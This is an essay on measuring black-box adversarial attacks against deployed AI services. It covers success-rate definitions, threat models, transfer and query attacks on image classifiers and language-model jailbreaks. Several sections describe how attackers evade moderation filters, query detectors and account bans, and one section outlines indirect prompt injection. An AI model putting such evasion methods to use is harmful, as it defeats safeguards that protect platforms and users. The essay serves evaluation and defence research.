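# Evaluating black-box adversarial attacks on deployed AI systems

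## What these tests measure and why a hidden target makes it hard

A black-box adversarial attack is an attempt to make an AI system fail by feeding it deliberately altered or constructed inputs, without access to its weights, gradients or other internal workings. Anyone who attacks a commercial AI service over the internet lacks this access, as does nearly everyone who tests one from outside. The result of such a test is usually a success rate, the percentage of targeted behaviors that the tester got the system to produce. Most of the difficulty with these tests arises because the tester can't see inside the system that the percentage describes.

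The idea of an adversarial example developed in image recognition. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person. One is an ordinary photograph. The other has a faint pattern of pixel changes, computed to make a particular neural network classify the sign as a yield sign. An input altered like this, often imperceptibly, is an adversarial example. Researchers commonly limit the size of the change by requiring that no pixel of the altered image x′ differ from the original x by more than a fixed amount ε, written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder.

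Providers train language models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should have refused. Usually no ε applies, since the text can look as strange as the attacker likes. Success is also harder to define than when an attack only has to change a label. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack on a goal G as successful if a judge function, given G and the model's output, returns 1. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model, and it has to decide whether the output delivers what the attacker wanted.

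The standard summary figure is the attack success rate, or ASR. The name suggests the share of attacks that work. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, the published figures count goals instead. A goal is one thing the attacker tries to achieve, such as one image misclassified or one forbidden request answered, and the attacker may get several tries at it. If K is the number of tries allowed per goal, then

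ASR = (goals achieved within K tries) ÷ (goals attempted).

If an attacker makes 10 tries at each of 100 goals, and 60 of the 1,000 tries succeed, spread over 30 of the goals, then 6% of the tries worked but the ASR is 30%. A reader who sees "30%" without "K = 10" can't tell that it is the share of goals reached within 10 tries, not the share of tries that worked.

### Four kinds of attack

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. An attacker who has the model itself can compute its gradients, which measure how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and use them to search for an input that makes the model fail. Nobody outside the provider can do this to a closed service.

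The other three kinds of attack work without inspecting the target. In their survey *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sort 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by method. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs the white-box procedure on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hopes the result also fools the target. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends an input to the target, reads the answer, adjusts the input and tries again. Hybrid attacks combine the two. The surrogate may supply a good starting point for the queries, or the target's answers may help make the surrogate more like the target.

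The hidden target limits each method differently. Transfer can require no queries before the final attempt, but its success rate varies widely. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. Querying is more dependable but can be very expensive. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked an image classifier on their own machines using only queries. Their targeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When they could see only the top label, without its score, the median rose to 2.7 million. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that one commercial image service then charged, that many queries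 would cost roughly $6,500 for a single image.

### The target is more than a model

A test of a hosted language model targets the whole system that handles a request, which may include several components besides the model. The provider's software can reformat or trim the input, and an input filter, often a separate classifier, can block it. A router can choose which of several models will answer, perhaps a cheaper one for requests that look simple. The model then answers or refuses, and an output filter can still withhold its response. The provider also caps how many requests a customer may send and bans customers whose traffic looks abusive.

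Tests by Xin and colleagues with 417 harmful requests show how much it matters to test the whole system rather than the model alone. Two of their attacks succeeded 98% and 99% of the time against the open model Mistral-7B, so they look about equally effective when only the model is tested. But when the researchers applied OpenAI's moderation filter to both the input and the output, 37% of the first attack's samples went undetected at both stages, compared with none of the second's. Some undetected samples may still have failed against the model, so the first attack could succeed at most 37% of the time with the filter in place. Nearly every attack they tried could be detected by at least one of the filters they examined, and they suggest that earlier studies, which tested models alone, may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. That seems right, but a real service may not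 use the filter that would catch a given attack. Existing attacks also mostly target the model's training and ignore filters, and an attacker who expects a filter can target that too.

A filter's effect also varies from attack to attack. In one set of results in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), an input filter cut one attack's single-try success rate from 83% to zero, while another attack's rate rose from 60% to 63%. A different filter left the first attack's rate unchanged and cut a third attack's from 79% to under 1%. In the *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audit of input-side defences, every defence designed for single messages raised the attack success rate in at least one condition, and the largest effect in the study was an increase in attack success.

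Image services have a simpler version of the same complication. Kurakin and colleagues note that rounding pixel values to 8 bits can defeat an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation. The winning defence team in the 2017 competition they describe removed noise from images before classifying them. A service that recompresses uploads to save space may therefore weaken an attack, even if no one intended it as a defence.

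From outside, the evaluator sees only the combined output of all these parts. Suppose a request gets past the input filter with probability a, the model then complies with probability m, and the output filter then lets the answer through with probability b. The evaluator observes a success rate of a × m × b, which is 20% when a = 0.5, m = 0.8 and b = 0.5. A system with no filters and a model that complies 20% of the time has the same success rate. A trick that bypassed both filters could raise the first system's rate to 80% but would not help against the second, which has no filters. Reading the refusals may not reveal which part blocked a request, since a filter and a model can return the same sentence.

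Account controls raise a different problem because they can stop the experiment. If the provider bans the test account after goal 60 of 100, the remaining 40 have no result. Those 40 count as failures if the test represents an attacker with only one account, but as missing data if the attacker could open another. The evaluator has to decide which attacker the test represents before any ban occurs.

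### The first attacks on hosted classifiers

Research on live services began with a small task, recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard research dataset. Early in 2016 Papernot and colleagues attacked a classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for its customers, and it misclassified 84.24% of their altered images. A few months later, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reported the same attack on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. The researchers had the service label 100 digit images, trained a surrogate model on those labels, and used the surrogate to choose further images to send. They then altered 10,000 test digits to fool the surrogate and counted how many the service got wrong.

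| Queries used to train the surrogate | Amazon, neural network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, neural network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (with query-saving refinements) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The headline rates were 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, both after 800 queries and with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, as the surrogate. The 800 queries were used only to build the surrogate, and measuring the rate meant sending another 10,000 images.

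The researchers knew more about their targets than the phrase "classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google" suggests. They had uploaded the MNIST training set to both services themselves, and each service had automatically trained a model on it. In the MetaMind paper, Papernot and colleagues say they attacked "models created for our own account". So they knew the task, the ten possible labels and every training image. They did not know what kind of model each service had built, but a page of Amazon's documentation revealed that its model was logistic regression, a type the researchers considered especially easy to fool. Google never disclosed its method.

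Liu, Chen and colleagues made this objection the same year in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), writing that the training and test sets were "controlled by the attacker". The attack itself did not use the uploaded training images, though. In the MetaMind experiment, the researchers repeated the attack starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and 78.72% of the altered images still fooled the service. The experiments are good evidence that the method works without the training data, but much weaker evidence about any product a company had built for the public.

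Two more details affect what the percentages mean. The researchers let each pixel change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is a large change even if a person can still read the digit. The Amazon model was also 92.17% accurate on unaltered test digits, so it got nearly 8% of them wrong without any attack.

Liu and colleagues chose a more opaque target, the image service Clarifai, whose model, training data and list of labels were all unknown to them. They built their attacks entirely on public models, without querying Clarifai to train a surrogate, and then submitted 100 original images and 400 altered ones. Clarifai gave labels irrelevant to the true content to 57% of the targeted images built on a single surrogate and 76% of those built on several. Only 2% and 18%, respectively, received labels close to the ones the researchers were aiming for. The researchers had to judge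 closeness themselves, because Clarifai's vocabulary did not match the one their surrogates used. Testing on Clarifai therefore avoided the objection about training data but made success harder to define.

### One success, or a rate

In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision. Unlike the Google service of 2016, it came already trained on Google's own data. Google did not publish a full list of its labels, and its confidence scores did not behave like probabilities. The researchers changed a photograph of a dog step by step until it looked like a photograph of skiers. The service labelled it as a dog throughout, and "dog" was still the top label for the finished picture, at 91%.

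The skiing example is an existence proof. It shows that Google's service can be fooled this way, but not whether the attack would work on nine photographs in ten or one in a thousand. The 99.2% figure in the same paper comes from a classifier on the researchers' own machines, and the skiing example is no evidence that it also holds for Google's. A failed attempt to find a successful attack proves even less, since another attacker may search harder.

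Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a poll estimates a vote. They argue that this probability is meaningful only if the test specifies a criterion of success, a distribution of goals (the population of images or requests from which the tested ones are sampled), and the conditions of the attack, which cover the attacker's information and resources and how the attack runs. If any of these is missing, the percentage describes only the inputs that were tested. They accept that much adversarial testing does not aim to estimate a rate. Searching for examples of bad behaviour is useful even without counting the attempts.

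When the target is hidden, an evaluator can't control or verify everything that affects the success rate. The evaluator has only the provider's documentation and the system's answers to work out what the target is, and as the Amazon case shows, a single page of documentation can change what a result means. The provider can swap the model or retune a filter halfway through a test, and the final percentage would then average over two systems. It can also be unclear whether an attack succeeded. For the skiing photograph, the service still listed "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67% below "dog", so the attack had not removed every correct label. Jailbreaks are harder to judge, because an answer can sound compliant and contain nothing useful.

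Testers can show that an attack is possible despite the first two unknowns, because they need only one success that holds up to inspection and the date it occurred. To measure a success rate, they need the target to stay unchanged from the first query to the last, and anyone who uses the rate later needs to know which target was tested.

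## Writing down what the attacker knows, sees and can spend

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can observe and can spend. Calling an attack "black-box" doesn't specify these things, because researchers use the term for attackers with very different powers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences held between 2019 and 2021. In one paper, the black-box attacker knew nothing about the target and had no similar data. In another, the attacker had ready-made models for the same task. In a third, the black-box target was an unknown model trained on exactly the same dataset as the white-box model. One paper described its attacker as having both "no access to the target model" and "API access to the target model" in a single sentence.

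Apruzzese and colleagues would drop terms like "black-box" and instead state whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component of the system. "Black-box" is probably too common to disappear, but an evaluator can use it and still list how much the attacker knows about each component.

### What the attacker starts with and what comes back

A good starting point is the scheme that Suya and colleagues built from their 164 attacks on image classifiers. Besides sorting the attacks by method, they sorted them by the attacker's position, along four axes:

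- Query access is whether the attacker can try things out on the target before sending the final input. Someone writing malware for a stranger's computer usually can't test it on that computer's scanner. At the other extreme, someone who owns a device with an encrypted model inside can query it without limit.
- Feedback is how much each answer reveals. The service may return only a label, or scores for the k most likely labels (top-k), or scores for every label. Even k = 1 gives more than a bare label, since the attacker can watch the score rise or fall.
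- Data quality is how far the attacker's data overlaps with the distribution the target learned from, in the images or in the labels. The overlap can be absent, partial or complete.
- Data quantity is whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

Public pretrained models complicate the last two axes. An attacker who downloads one may own no images but still benefits from the data its developers trained it on. Suya and colleagues therefore treat pretrained models as another axis and classify such an attack by the quality of the data used to train the downloaded model.

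Feedback matters only to an attacker who can query, so the axes give a grid of 24 cells. The survey found no attacks in half of them.

| Attacker's own data | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, too little to train on | studied | studied | one attack | studied |
| No overlap, plenty | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Partial overlap, too little to train on | studied | empty | empty | studied |
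| Partial overlap, plenty | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Complete overlap, too little to train on | studied | studied | empty | studied |
| Complete overlap, plenty | studied | studied | empty | studied |

The survey stops in 2023, and later work may have filled some of these gaps. Commercial image services usually return top-k scores, but the survey listed only one attack for that setting, by Ilyas and colleagues. Clarifai's models give scores for at most 200 labels, and Google Cloud Vision draws on tens of thousands of labels, of which an ordinary customer wants only a few. Suya and colleagues developed a stronger top-k attack, but in most comparisons it still did worse than an existing attack that used only labels. A low success rate against a top-k service may therefore only mean that nobody has learned to use the scores well.

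The empty rows matter for a similar reason. An attacker can collect any number of roughly suitable pictures from the internet but is unlikely to get a sample of a company's private training data. Suya and colleagues call plentiful, partly overlapping data perhaps the most relevant practical case, but they also say that no overlap is closest to real services, because providers keep their training data secret. The first view seems more convincing, because a commercial model may well have learned from public images that the attacker also has. Secrecy stops the attacker from knowing how much the data overlaps, but it doesn't prevent the overlap. An evaluator who can't establish the overlap should record it as "unknown" rather than "none".

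### What less feedback costs in queries

Ilyas and colleagues measured how the feedback an attacker receives affects an attack. They defined three restricted settings, each modelled on a real service, and ran a targeted attack in each against the classifier on their own machines. No pixel could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column below shows what the queries in each row would have cost at Clarifai's price at the time, $2.40 per thousand.

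| Setting | What the attacker saw in the test | Service with a similar limit | Success rate | Median queries | Price per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | Scores for all labels | Clarifai's adult-content detector | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Partial information | Top label and its score | Google Cloud Vision | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Label only | Top label | Google Photos | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

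The success rates are similar, but the median number of queries is more than 200 times as high in the bottom row as in the top row. Someone who read only the success rates would conclude that hiding the scores hardly protects a service. The rates are high because Ilyas and colleagues allowed a very large number of queries, one million in the query-limited setting. The label-only figure also comes from 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the others.

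Most of the 54-fold increase in the median between the last two rows comes from having to estimate the missing score. Without a score, the attacker can't tell whether a small change helped, so Ilyas and colleagues estimated one by adding random noise to the image 50 times and checking how the target label ranked each time. Each measurement then takes 50 queries instead of one.

Their attack on Google Cloud Vision was further restricted because the service returned at most ten labels, and the number varied from image to image. "Dog" was not among the labels for the skiing photograph, so starting from that photograph would have left them with no "dog" score to increase. They started with the picture of the dog instead. They also allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1, twice the limit in their own tests.

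### The parts around the model

Suya and colleagues' axes describe the attacker's relation to a model. The software around the model needs a separate description, because an attack can be much weaker if the attacker doesn't know about a single processing step. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much a label-only attack had to change an image before the classifier got it wrong. Against the bare model, their strongest attack needed an average change of 3.6 in Euclidean distance. When the system first shrank each image from 1,024 pixels across to 224 by a common method, the same attack needed 25.5, about seven times as much. Shrinking the image removed many of the attack's changes, so it wasted queries on differences that never reached the model. A version that took the resizing into account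 needed only 6.0. Cropping weakened the original attack much less, raising the figure from 3.6 to 4.2.

An attacker can learn a model's preprocessing by querying it. Sitawarin and colleagues tested a guess-and-check method on public models hosted on Hugging Face. Finding the crop took 52 queries on average, and finding the level of JPEG compression took 70. Finding an arbitrary resizing step took 632, but only about 50 if the attacker considered just the commonly used sizes. The attacker needs to do this only once and can then attack any number of images. The method works only if the true setting is among the candidates, and the researchers chose models whose published settings let them check the answers. Even so, it is odd for a threat model to list "preprocessing unknown" when it allows 10,000 queries, because the attacker could find out the preprocessing with a few hundred.

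*Preprocessors Matter!* concerns attackers who can query the target, while *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers attackers who can't. The second paper examined Magika, which feeds its model only selected bytes of each file. Transfer success fell significantly when the attacker didn't know which bytes the target used. Even without this knowledge, almost every attack worked once the attacker made changes larger than those used in training.

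Processing can also help the attacker. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated pictures on images processed in ways that online platforms process uploads. In a transfer test of the paper's own attack, the detectors caught 68% of the altered pictures before JPEG compression and 55% after it. But blurring noticeably weakened two other attacks. An evaluator who doesn't know how a platform processes uploads therefore can't assume that the true success rate is lower than the rate measured without processing.

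The model may also be a small part of what the attacker has to get past. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, describe Facebook's spam defences as four layers. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the last examines the content itself, for example with a nudity detector. An attacker who sends thousands of slightly different pictures in a few hours would probably fail at the first layer. The same upload can also get different responses at different times. Most research papers attack only the detector in the last layer.

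### Counting the cost

Attack papers usually report the resources an attack uses as a number of queries. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 88 papers and found that only three gave any cost in money and none measured human effort.

A 2021 contest shows that a query count alone can mislead. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, so that seven detectors passed all of them while the pages still looked the same. Four teams succeeded. The winners used 320 queries, just over half the 608 used by the contestant in third place. But the winners were two people who made their last submission on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12, which makes 84 person-days against 12. The gap in actual work was surely smaller, because the winners deliberately waited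 to see what others would do. The fourth-placed team used 9,982 queries, apparently sent by a program with little human effort. Which of these attacks is most efficient therefore depends on whether the attacker is short of queries or people.

Some queries also cost more than others. A moderation service exists to catch forbidden pictures, and an attacker whose practice pictures keep getting caught will attract attention. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query flagged if the service classifies it as bad, and write the cost of an attack as

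cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the price of any query and c_flagged is the extra price of a flagged one. In their tests of existing label-only attacks on an ordinary image classifier, the service would have flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries.

They then attacked a commercial detector of adult images, using 200 pictures. An existing attack called RayS needed 225 queries per picture, and the detector flagged 172 of them. Their own stealthier version needed 311 queries, but the detector flagged only 79. To estimate how many accounts each attack would use up, they applied Meta's published rule that a user who breaks the content standards seven times can't post for a day. If the attacker abandons an account at that point, RayS uses up about 25 accounts per picture and the stealthy version about 12. They measured the query counts but calculated the account figures.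 The detector they attacked is a paid service that expects adult images and has no penalty for sending them. An attacker could also wait out the one-day ban instead of opening a new account, although ten violations lead to a 30-day ban.

Avoiding flags can take too many extra queries. Among the attacks by Debenedetti and colleagues that minimise overall (Euclidean) change, the stealthiest cuts flagged queries by about a third on one benchmark but makes about 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. They think such attacks are worthwhile only if avoiding one flagged query justifies making roughly 1,000 ordinary ones. From the posting limits of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that a flagged query on those sites is equivalent to between 1,000 and 10,000 ordinary ones, so the attacks could be worthwhile there. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that earlier attacks assume either that all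 queries count equally or that only flagged ones matter, and designs attacks for any ratio in between. Because an evaluator rarely knows the ratio for a particular service, Debenedetti and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting both counts and letting readers weight them.

A service can also detect an attack by looking for patterns across queries. Query-based attacks send long series of nearly identical images, and Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, built a detector that looks for such series. It stores a short fingerprint of every image it receives and compares each new image with the stored ones. In tests it detected most attacks within two to six queries, and the attacks' success rate fell to zero when the system rejected every query it detected. Switching accounts doesn't help the attacker much, because the detector compares images across all accounts. But attackers have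 since found ways around Blacklight, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) warns that detectors of this type can flag innocent users, such as someone submitting stills from a security camera. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) mentions two ways a service can respond to a detected query. It can reject the query, in which case the attacker loses only that query, or ban the account, which can end the attack.

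Transfer attacks largely avoid these costs but use computing time on the attacker's own machines. That computing time belongs in the threat model too, because Suya and colleagues found that some attacks reached higher success rates when they were given equal running time instead of an equal number of steps.

All of this assumes that someone would bother with a sophisticated attack. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained records from a commercial phishing detector that had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in one month. They went through 4,600 and stopped after finding 100 that might have been deliberate attempts at evasion. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name, blurring the logo and cropping, none of which requires any knowledge of machine learning. The sample omits pages that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would not have marked them as uncertain.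 Still, an evaluator who tests only expensive attacks may overstate the cost of evading a service that a blurred logo can defeat. The threat model should also identify who gains from a successful attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) categorizes documented "real-world" attacks and separates out those that academics carried out without malice, where it is unclear who else would want to.

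### The same questions for language models

Every axis of the grid made for image classifiers has a counterpart for language models, though the fit is imperfect and the kinds of access are more varied. Someone using a chat product reaches the model through an app that adds the provider's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. The app may also add search tools, memory of past conversations and extra filters. A developer who sends requests through a programming interface typically writes the system prompt and, for many models, can also adjust the sampling settings, which control how random the answers are. Someone using a product that another company has built on the model controls only the user's message. If an attack depends on writing the system prompt, its success rate applies to developers and is weak evidence of what someone typing into the app could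 achieve.

The feedback differs too. Some developer interfaces return probabilities for the few most likely next words or word fragments, much like top-k scores, but many return only text. Text can still reveal more than a label, because the attacker can learn what to change from a partial answer or an explained refusal. The threat model should record whether the attacker can recognize a refusal. A service might return an error code that identifies the filter, a stock sentence that could have come from any component, or a deliberately vague answer that doesn't look like a refusal. In the last case, the attacker may not know that the attempt failed, and the evaluator may wrongly count it as a success.

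If an attacker needs a ten-message conversation to get an answer, that is ten queries but arguably one try, so the evaluation has to define which of these the attempt budget K counts. It also matters whether the attacker can return to an earlier point in the conversation. A developer can usually resend a conversation from any point, so a refusal at the sixth message doesn't waste the first five. A customer-service chatbot that ends the conversation after a refusal doesn't allow this. With random sampling, even repeating a message is a new try. If a message works 5% of the time and the tries are independent, ten tries succeed at least once about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

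Some attackers never interact with the model directly. NIST's 2025 taxonomy separates direct prompting, in which the attacker is the user, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the model later reads while doing a task for someone else. NIST lists the ability to alter such material, called resource control, as a separate capability from query access. The attacker's goal is often to make the model act against its own user, for instance by leaking that user's files, rather than to get a forbidden answer. A threat model for this attacker should state how much text they control, how it reaches the model, what tools the model can use, and whether the user must approve its actions. The attacker usually can't see the victim's session, which resembles Suya and colleagues' no-query column, but anyone who can open an account with the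 same product can practise there first.

### A threat model filled in

The same loophole exists for image moderation. Suppose a photo-sharing site screens uploads with a hosted moderation service that anyone can buy. The attack figures for this example come from Debenedetti and colleagues' test of RayS on the commercial detector. After 172 flagged queries per picture, the median picture needed a change of 32/255 to get past the detector, so the success rate at that limit was 50%.

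| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get a forbidden picture accepted by the site |
| Target | The moderation service with any processing it applies, and the site's account rules |
| Starting pictures | 200 adult images |
| Permitted change | At most 32/255 per pixel, and the picture must still show what it showed before |
| Knowledge of the model | None: no training data and no surrogate |
| Knowledge of the processing | Only that the service takes ordinary 8-bit images |
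| Knowledge of the site | Which moderation service it uses |
| Feedback | A score from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 means flagged |
| Budget per picture | 225 queries, 172 of them flagged |
| Where the practice queries go | The attacker's own paid account with the moderation service, which has no penalty for flagged pictures |
| Site's account rule | An account is lost after seven flagged uploads |
| Detection of similar queries | None |
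| Price of queries | $2.40 per thousand |
| Success | The finished picture scores 3 or lower, and the site accepts it |

On these terms, a 50% success rate is a serious weakness. For about 54 cents a picture, an attacker can practise privately on the paid account, find out which half of the pictures work, and upload only those. If the site uses the same threshold as the paid account and doesn't recompress the pictures before checking them, it never receives one that it would flag.

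The line about practice queries would change if the attacker had to send them to the site itself, perhaps because the moderation service had stopped selling to the public. The attack algorithm and the 50% success rate would stay the same, but each picture would use up about 25 accounts. Since half the pictures fail, the attacker would need about 50 accounts for each one that gets through, if every picture uses its full query budget. The 50% rate is almost no help in predicting how an attacker with a single account would do, because the site would close that account after seven of the 172 flagged queries. The evaluator would have to run a new test with that limit.

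The changed line also changes which attack is better. With a private account, RayS costs less, at 54 cents a picture compared with 75 cents for the stealthy version. On the site itself, the stealthy version is better because it reaches the same 50% with about half as many accounts.

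## Measuring transfer to a model nobody outside can inspect

An attacker who can't test attacks on a service, or can't risk losing the accounts, can build the attack on a surrogate model and send the service only the finished input. An evaluator can measure this threat by doing the same and counting the inputs that work. The evaluator will find it harder to tell how many of them worked because of the attack, and how far the result applies to services that weren't tested.

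Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, give a standard definition of transfer. Let f be the target, f′ the surrogate and δ the change that the attacker computes on f′. The attack transfers for an image x if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

which means that the target's answer changes. Taken literally, this would count an image that the service first got wrong and now gets right. An evaluator should count only changes away from a correct answer, and therefore needs the service's answer to every unaltered image.

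Suppose a service gets 20 of 200 unaltered images wrong. Of the other 180, random noise of the same size as the attack breaks 8, and the attack breaks 44. Three different percentages follow:

- Raw error rate: (20 + 44) ÷ 200 = 32%, if the service still gets the first 20 wrong.
- Transfer rate among images first classified correctly: 44 ÷ 180 = 24.4%.
- Excess over noise: (44 − 8) ÷ 180 = 20 percentage points.

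The raw transfer rate includes mistakes the service would make without the attack. The 24.4% is still the best measure of the threat, since an attacker doesn't care why the service gets an image wrong. The excess over the failure rate under noise shows how much the surrogate contributed. If noise had caused errors on 40 of the 180 images, the transfer rate would still be 24.4%, but the finding would be that the service handles noisy images poorly.

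Jailbreak tests need similar controls. The evaluator should send each request without the attack, because a request that the model answers anyway needs no jailbreak. The evaluator should also send each request with meaningless filler of the same length in place of the attack. Both controls should get as many tries per request as the attack does, since repeating a request can be enough to get an answer.

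### Four commercial image services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first large-scale study of transfer to commercial services. They attacked Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. The object recognition task used 20 photographs from each of ten classes in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. The other task was classifying 200 faces as male or female, which Google's service doesn't offer.

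For each task, the researchers altered the same 200 seed images in 180 settings, making 36,000 altered images. Each setting paired a surrogate model with one of nine attack algorithms, and the surrogates differed in architecture, depth, pretraining and training data. The researchers changed no pixel by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this still left faint noise that a person could notice.

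The surrogates had ten classes and the services used far larger sets of labels, so the researchers needed two rules to decide whether a service had made a mistake. First, they looked at each service's answers to the original images and picked by hand the labels that fitted each class. "Sports", for instance, could count as correct for a baseball. Second, they ignored labels with low confidence, setting the thresholds to discard as many weak labels as possible without losing much accuracy on unaltered images. Using only the top label would have been unfair, since AWS labelled one baseball picture "sports" at 91.7%, "sphere" at 86.7% and "baseball" at 78.9%.

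An altered image counted as misclassified if no accepted label for its true class remained above the threshold. It counted as matched if the service returned a label for the wrong class that the surrogate predicted. A service can return labels for both classes, so a matched image is not always misclassified.

| Service | Confidence threshold | Average misclassification rate | Average matching rate | Misclassification with random patterns |
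|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50% | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 10% | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 50% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 10% | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The two columns of averages cover the 162 settings whose surrogates were ResNets, a common type of image classifier. They show roughly what an attacker could expect from picking one of those settings at random. They are raw rates, meaning the researchers divided by all the altered images they sent.

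Mao and colleagues discourage ranking the services by these figures. They tested only a few classes and wrote the label lists themselves, so the misclassification rate is too high if a list omits acceptable labels and too low if it accepts wrong ones. The ranking also depends on the measure. Aliyun has the lowest misclassification rate but almost the highest matching rate, while Baidu has the second-highest misclassification rate and the lowest matching rate.

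The last column comes from a side experiment. The researchers moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, and redrew the pattern until it fooled the surrogate, up to 1,000 times. These crude patterns did better on every service than the average attack. This suggests that heavy noise alone could account for many of the failures, although the patterns aren't a pure noise control because the researchers used the surrogate to select them.

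Mao and colleagues found that the misclassification rate had a correlation above 0.8 with the total (Euclidean) size of the change, but of at most 0.41 with the largest change to any pixel. "Noise of equal size" should therefore mean noise that matches the attack on both measures. Noise that moves every pixel by the maximum is an unfair control for an attack that moves only a few pixels that far, because its total change is larger.

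Several laboratory findings did not carry over to the commercial services:

- Earlier work had found that simpler surrogates were better. On the object task, ResNets of three depths did about equally well. Among surrogates of another type, VGG, the one with 16 layers beat both the shallower and the deeper ones by about 8 points.
- VGG surrogates had transferred best in the laboratory, but no architecture dominated here.
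- Pushing the attack until the surrogate's raw scores strongly favoured the wrong class, a common way to improve transfer, often didn't help.

Simple single-step attacks transferred better than their stronger iterative versions, as earlier work had found. Liu and colleagues' 2016 conclusion that targeted attacks almost never transfer held only in part. Every service here had a matching rate clearly above zero, but the rates were still low, and the researchers didn't subtract the matches that unaltered images would have produced.

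Pretraining the surrogate on the whole of ImageNet made it more accurate and raised the matching rate, but lowered the misclassification rate by about 2 points. If pretraining makes a surrogate more like the target, both rates should have risen. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the most accurate surrogate gives the hardest test.

### Many images do not replace many targets

In a regression on the object task, the identity of the service alone explained 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates. Adding the surrogate's training and the attack algorithm raised this to 89.9%. The service therefore mattered more than the surrogate's training and the algorithm on this task, but it explained much less of the variation in the face task (15% for women and 35% for men).

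Suppose someone wants to predict the average misclassification rate of a fifth service. The four known rates have a mean of 14.0% and a standard deviation, s, of about 8.5 points. With n services, a rough 95% prediction interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where t is 3.18 for n = 4. This gives 14.0 ± 30.3, and since a rate can't be negative, the interval runs from zero to about 44%.

The formula does not include the number of images. Each of the four averages comes from 32,400 altered images (200 seed images in 162 settings) and has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Ten times as many images would reduce the sampling error within each service but leave the interval almost unchanged. Testing more services would narrow it, and with 20 services and the same spread, the upper end would fall to about 32%. It could not fall much further, because the remaining width would reflect real differences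 between services.

The calculation assumes that the fifth service resembles a random draw from the same population as the other four, that the rates follow a normal distribution, and that the evaluator uses the same images, attacks and scoring rules. All three assumptions are doubtful. Mao and colleagues chose four leading companies, and a small company's service might be different. The rates fall into two pairs, near 21% and 7%, and a normal curve with this mean and spread would include negative rates. Because the researchers used different confidence thresholds, some of the spread may come from the scoring. The interval's exact limits are therefore unreliable, but it does show that results from four services reveal little about a fifth. A study of only one service can't estimate the spread at all.

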